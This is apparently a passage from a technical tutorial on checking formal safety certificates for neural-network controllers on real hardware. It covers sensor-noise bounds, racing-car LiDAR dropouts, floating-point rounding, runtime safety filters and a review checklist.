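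A certificate can also combine reachability analysis with an invariant set. If the vehicle starts within 1 metre of the centre and the noise is at most 0.1 metres, it is within 0.13 metres of the centre after 10 steps. The states within 0.13 metres form an invariant set, so the vehicle stays there. Reachability analysis covers the approach, where the motion may be strongly nonlinear, and the invariant set covers the rest of the run.

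The closed-loop analysis is also good for choosing the tolerance δ for a per-step certificate. Suppose noise may push the vehicle at most 10 centimetres from its noise-free path. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the deviation is at most 2δ, so δ can be 5 centimetres. At a gain of 0.6, this allows a noise bound of 8.3 centimetres. If the measured sensor errors exceed this bound, the engineer needs a better sensor or a controller that makes the loop more tolerant of noise.

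## Checking a certificate on the real system

A certificate's proof can be correct and still fail to protect the real machine, because the sensors, the plant or the software may not behave as the proof assumes. Engineers therefore have to test those assumptions on the hardware.

### What to record and compare

The test needs a log that records, for every control step, the reading exactly as it enters the network, the true value from an independent reference, the action the network computed, the action the motors carried out, and the time of each. Four comparisons then check different parts of the certificate.

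| Comparison | What a mismatch means |
|---|---|
| The reading and the true value | The sensor error exceeds ε |
| The logged action and the certified network's output for the same reading | The machine is not running the network in the proof |
| The certified network's outputs for the reading and for the true value | If the sensor error is within ε but the outputs differ by more than δ, the certificate is wrong |
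| The measured next state and the one that the plant model predicts | The plant differs from its equations by more than the closed-loop proof allows |

The second comparison often reveals ordinary mistakes, such as outdated weights or a distance given to the network in centimetres instead of metres. In the third, a single mismatch is enough to reject the certificate, because a proof must hold for every case it covers.

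For each reading outside the noise bound, the log should show how large the error was, how long it lasted and where it happened. If the lane-keeping vehicle has a gain of 0.6 and starts in the centre of its lane, a 1-metre sensor error lasting one step pushes it 0.6 metres to the side, and it then returns. If the same error lasts three steps, the vehicle ends up 1.05 metres from the centre. Even if 100 runs contain no error outside the bound, the true share of runs with such an error could be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

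A late reading is also an error, even if the sensor measured correctly. If the system is moving at 2.4 metres per second, a position reading that arrives 0.1 seconds late is off by 24 centimetres. A small noise bound also leaves out missing values, values stuck at a limit and repeated camera frames. The best places to look for these faults are where the sensor is likely to perform poorly, such as near glass or polished metal, or facing a low sun.

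### A racing car and its reflections

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, verified controllers for a one-tenth-scale racing car and then tested them on the real car. The car drives down a corridor and takes a right-angle turn at up to about 2.4 metres per second. Its LiDAR can measure distances up to 5 metres along 1,081 rays. The controllers in the driving tests used 21 of these rays and set the steering angle ten times a second. Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve controllers by reinforcement learning, six with the DDPG algorithm and six with TD3.

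The car had to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, from any starting point in a 20-centimetre range across the corridor. The verification tool Verisig proved that it would with seven of the 12 controllers, ran out of time on four and crashed on one. The proofs assumed that each ray gives the exact distance to the wall it hits.

Verisig divided the starting range into pieces 0.2 or 0.5 centimetres wide, and each piece took an average of 1 to 2.5 hours. Analysing the network took only about a tenth of this time. The LiDAR model was harder to analyse, because a small change in the car's position or heading can make a ray hit a different wall, and each case needs its own analysis. With 41 rays, Verisig finished 98 of 100 pieces for one controller. It did not complete a proof for either controller with 61 rays.

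Each 21-ray controller then drove the real car ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

| Controller | Verified in the model | Safe runs, covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 units per layer, no. 1 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 64 units per layer, no. 2 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
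| DDPG, 64 units per layer, no. 3 | No | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 units per layer, no. 1 | No | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 units per layer, no. 2 | No | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 units per layer, no. 3 | No | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| TD3, all six | Five of six | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

With the surfaces covered, 109 of 120 runs were safe. With them uncovered, the TD3 controllers were safe in 54 of 60 runs and the DDPG controllers in only 22 of 60. One verified DDPG controller was safe in none of its ten uncovered runs and another in two, while two that Verisig could not verify were each safe in eight.

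Verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 covered runs (91 percent), and unverified controllers in 45 of 50 (90 percent). These results suggest that the model was fairly accurate, but they don't show that verified controllers were safer. Ivanov and colleagues nevertheless conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe driving when the real corridor resembles the model. In the uncovered corridor, the training algorithm mattered far more than whether a controller had been verified.

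The crashes came from missing LiDAR returns. When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the scanner receives nothing and reports its maximum distance. A wall 1 metre away then looks like 5 metres of open space. This still happened occasionally with the surfaces covered, so some verified controllers crashed then too.

As with other dropouts, a separate limit on how many rays can go missing is more useful than raising ε to 4 metres. If up to five of the 21 rays may be missing, there are 27,896 possible patterns. A verifier could check each pattern for a single step, but a closed-loop proof would also have to allow the pattern to change between steps.

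Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the problem in simulation by removing five random rays near the corner. The verified DDPG controller that had crashed in every uncovered run was safe in 24 percent of these simulated runs, while two TD3 controllers were safe in 75 and 83 percent. This simulation would have been an easy way to find the problem before the hardware tests, but someone would have had to think of the fault first. Attempts to train a controller that could handle the missing rays failed.

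### Adding the faults to the model

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, used recordings of 115 of these real runs to build a model of the missing returns:

1. The recordings did not include the car's true position, so they estimated it from the scans and the car's equations of motion.
2. They calculated the scan that a perfect LiDAR would give at each estimated position, and marked a ray as faulty if the real distance differed by more than a threshold.
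3. They trained a network to predict which rays would be faulty. The noise model sets those rays to the maximum distance.
4. They trained another network, the *denoiser*, to turn a faulty scan back into a perfect one before it reaches the controller.
5. They verified the car, noise model, denoiser and controller together.

The noise model used in the proof predicted every ray correctly in 87 percent of scans. The steering commands that a controller would give for real and modelled scans differed little on average, but the largest difference was sometimes the full steering range of 30 degrees.

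In simulated runs without the denoiser, the noise model predicted some crash rates well and others badly. One TD3 controller was safe in 92 percent of simulated runs and 9 of 10 real ones, while one DDPG controller was safe in 88 percent of simulated runs but only 4 of 10 real ones. Waite and colleagues had too little data to set some aside for testing, so they used the training runs for the scan and steering comparisons. The positions also came from the faulty scans, so the noise model may include some position errors as sensor faults.

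The final proof covers that TD3 controller with the denoiser, for the same 20-centimetre starting range and a single initial heading and distance from the front wall. It required 8,236 pieces, which took an average of three hours each, or about 2.8 years of computing time spread over many processor cores.

This proof is much closer to the real corridor than the original ones, but it covers only the modelled faults. At a given position and heading, the noise model always removes the same rays. If 13 percent of scans differ from the model and these mismatches are independent, only about one 70-scan run in 17,000 would match the model in every scan. Many mismatches may be harmless, but the proof does not cover them. Waite and colleagues also did not test the denoiser on the real car. The controller was already safe in 9 of 10 uncovered runs without it, so a test would need many runs to show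 an improvement.

### Guarantees that cover too little

Some certificates are too weak to be worth testing on hardware. Bukhari and colleagues trained one network for their Lego-road car in the ordinary way, then a second with a penalty for violating the robustness property. The second network satisfied the property far more often on images altered to cause violations. But its horizontal coordinate could be proved only to stay between 8 and 107 pixels in a 112-pixel image, a range no narrower than the ordinary network's. They report no driving tests, so there is no evidence of how either network steers the car.

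In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated centimetre-scale drone modelled on a gliding seed. Every half second, a network with 11 hidden units shifts the drone's centre of mass to keep it on a straight descending path. They wanted to prove that the network always pitches the drone down when it is too far above the path and up when it is too far below.

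The proofs for the ordinary network succeeded only at distances of at least 46 above the path and 42 below it. Training on deliberately perturbed inputs reduced the minimum distance above the path to 30 but left the one below it at 42. In the same units, the horizontal positions in the training data ranged only from about 0.5 to 42. Kessler and colleagues consider these guarantees too weak for real use.

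Kessler and colleagues had slightly more success with CORA, the reachability tool. They used it to show that the network with this extra training brings the drone within 2 units of the path after 20 seconds. The set computed for the ordinary network was too wide to show the same. But only the drone's starting height could vary, and the other five state variables had exact starting values. Larger starting sets made the computed sets grow uncontrollably, and some computations took more than eight hours. The model also leaves out turbulence, a serious omission for a drone designed to drift on the wind, and they did not test a real drone.

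A statistical certificate can also cover too small a region. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) tested controllers on a real cart-pole and a real four-rotor drone. Their certificates guarantee, with 99 percent confidence, that at most 1 percent of simulated runs from a stated region break a safety or performance limit. For one fixed controller, 459 independent runs without a failure would be enough to guarantee this.

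A cart-pole controller certified only for a small starting region failed to stabilise the real pole. Further training extended the region to 6.14 times its original size, and the resulting controller worked. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large region is essential for moving a controller from simulation to hardware. Their results do not fully support this, because a controller trained on the small region with noise in its observations and actions also balanced the real pole, though less steadily than after further training. The controllers for the larger region also had more training, which may have helped regardless of the region's size.

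### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round after almost every operation. In the common 32-bit *floating-point* format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. If the computer subtracts before adding the 1, the result is 1.

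*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier can be sound for a network computed in exact real arithmetic and still give wrong bounds for the running program, because the program's output depends on the precision and order of its operations.

Manino and colleagues give an example with the activation function x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994. An error this small rarely matters on its own, but it contradicts the assumption of any proof that relies on the function never decreasing.

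In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for cases where rounding makes a certificate false. The certificates came from a program that computes in exact arithmetic and has been proved correct. For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at noise bounds between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, and a search at the usual bounds of 0.14 to 0.3 found none.

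Murray then altered the classifier of handwritten digits to make rounding errors much larger. The change adds a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracts the resulting effect at the output. These steps nearly cancel in exact arithmetic, so the certificates barely change, but the large intermediate values cause rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, but at least 24 of the altered network's 9,549 certificates were false. Rounding is therefore a minor concern for a normally trained 32-bit network, but a serious one for a network from an untrusted source.

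The remedy is to bound the rounding error separately. For a controller, let η be the most that rounding can move the action at any reading the certificate covers. Two computed actions then differ by at most

- δ + 2η

If δ is 0.01, an η of 0.000001 makes almost no difference, but an η of 0.004 raises the bound to 0.018.

Murray's certifier adds such a bound for classifiers. On the digits, this lowered the share of certified images only from 95.7 to 95.5 percent. On a harder set of colour photographs, the share fell from 46 to 19 percent, though measuring some of the rounding error in 64-bit arithmetic brought it back up to 33 percent. When the networks ran in 64-bit arithmetic, the rounding bound did not lower the share at all, while in 16-bit arithmetic the method could not certify any images. The theory doesn't yet cover tanh, the activation function in the racing-car controllers. For a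 controller with a few hundred neurons, 64-bit arithmetic is probably the easiest way to keep η small.

Another approach is to verify the program code directly. Manino and colleagues tried this with eight software verifiers on 912 neural-network programs. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11 percent of the programs and a wrong one for 3 percent, so they are not yet a reliable alternative.

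*Quantised* networks, which store numbers in very few bits to save time and energy, can have much larger errors. Suppose an 8-bit format stores the lane-keeping controller's gain in steps of 1/64. A gain of 0.101, which is barely enough to stabilise the vehicle, is rounded to 6/64, or about 0.094, and the vehicle slowly leaves its lane. The proof has to cover the quantised controller or include a bound on how far it departs from the original.

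In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) prove safety over unlimited time while allowing for small errors in sensing, computation and actuation. They first check whether a safe control rule stays safe under these errors, then verify that the network follows the rule despite them. They use a tool called Daisy to generate fixed-point code whose rounding error stays within the proven limit.

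Some rules fail the first check. Suppose a robot at distance p from a wall can only move forwards and picks a speed v for the next T seconds. In exact arithmetic, the rule p − Tv ≥ 0 prevents a collision. But once the robot reaches the wall, it must choose v = 0, and even a tiny error in v causes a collision. Braking earlier doesn't solve this, because small errors can still carry the robot to the wall. If the robot can also reverse, the rule p − T(v + d) ≥ 0 prevents a collision, where d is the largest error in speed. A published rule for adaptive cruise control also could not tolerate output errors. Teuber and colleagues changed it and proved the new version safe under bounded errors.

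### Responding while the machine is running

During normal operation, the software usually has no accurate reference, so it can't measure sensor error directly, but it can check the readings for contradictions. If two sensors measure the same distance and each is within ε of the truth, their readings differ by at most 2ε. A larger difference means that at least one sensor's error exceeds ε.

Another check uses the plant's equations to predict the range of the next reading. Suppose the lane-keeping vehicle has a gain of 0.6 and a noise bound of 0.1 metres, and its sensor reads 0.2. The true position is then between 0.1 and 0.3 metres, so after the correction the next reading should be between −0.11 and 0.31. A reading of 0.8 would show that one of the readings is outside the bound or that the plant model is wrong. This check is good at detecting sudden errors but bad at detecting constant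 ones. In this example, a constant offset of up to 2.1 metres would never trigger it, because consecutive readings would still agree closely enough. Detecting such an offset requires a second sensor that does not share it.

A *safety filter* can also change the controller's action when the state is uncertain. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, describe one for machines that estimate their state with a neural network. At each step, the filter does the following:

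1. It considers every observation within ε of the one received and uses CROWN to bound the state estimates that the network could produce.
2. It widens this range by the estimator's known maximum error. The resulting box contains the true state.
3. It uses safety values computed in advance by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to check whether the controller's action would keep every state in the box safe under the worst disturbance.
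4. If so, it lets the action through. Otherwise, it chooses the action with the best worst-case safety value.

Rober and colleagues tested this on a simulated aircraft taxiing by camera. Deliberate changes to the camera image of up to 0.021 per pixel steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway, but the GUARDIAN filter kept it on. Each decision took about 0.032 seconds, within the 0.1-second control step. In a simpler test with ε raised from 0.1 to 0.2, a competing filter based on a measurement-robust barrier function could not find an action at some steps, while GUARDIAN still kept the system safe.

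During part of the taxiing run, the box of possible positions extended past the edge of the runway. The aircraft was still safe because a full right turn was the correct response for every dangerous position in the box. The proof requires that a single response be correct for all such positions, and the software has to check this at run time. If the box reached both edges of the runway, a turn that helped at one edge could be dangerous at the other, and the guarantee would no longer apply. The theory also covers only one control input at a time.

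GUARDIAN's guarantee also depends on ε, and the filter can't detect when an error exceeds it. An engineer could give the filter a larger ε than the controller's certificate uses, so that it still protects the machine when readings are somewhat worse than expected, but it would then intervene more often. Larger faults need the contradiction checks and a fallback that doesn't rely on the suspect sensor. Rober and colleagues' results all come from simulations, so the filter would need testing on hardware too.

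The fallback has to take effect before the machine becomes unsafe. If the lane-keeping vehicle is 0.13 metres from the centre when its sensor fails and it then stops steering, it stays within 1 metre for 21 steps, which is the time available to detect the fault and either brake or switch to another sensor. A drone may have much less time, and it can't simply turn off its motors.

### A checklist for someone else's certificate

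1. Does the proof cover the exact network on the machine, including its input scaling, output limits and number format?
2. Does it cover one action or the whole feedback loop?
3. Which starting states and readings does it cover, and do the logged runs stay within them?
4. How did the engineers measure ε? Look for an independent reference, the number of separate runs and the conditions during recording.
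5. Which sensor faults does the noise model leave out? Ask specifically about missing, frozen and late readings.
6. Did the verifier prove every piece of the problem, and did a second tool confirm the result?
7. Is the guarantee tight enough to be useful? Compare δ with the full range of the action, and any guaranteed distance with the space available.
8. Did the hardware tests include conditions that are hard for the sensor, and did an uncertified controller take the same tests?
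9. What does the machine do when a reading is outside the noise bound, and how quickly?
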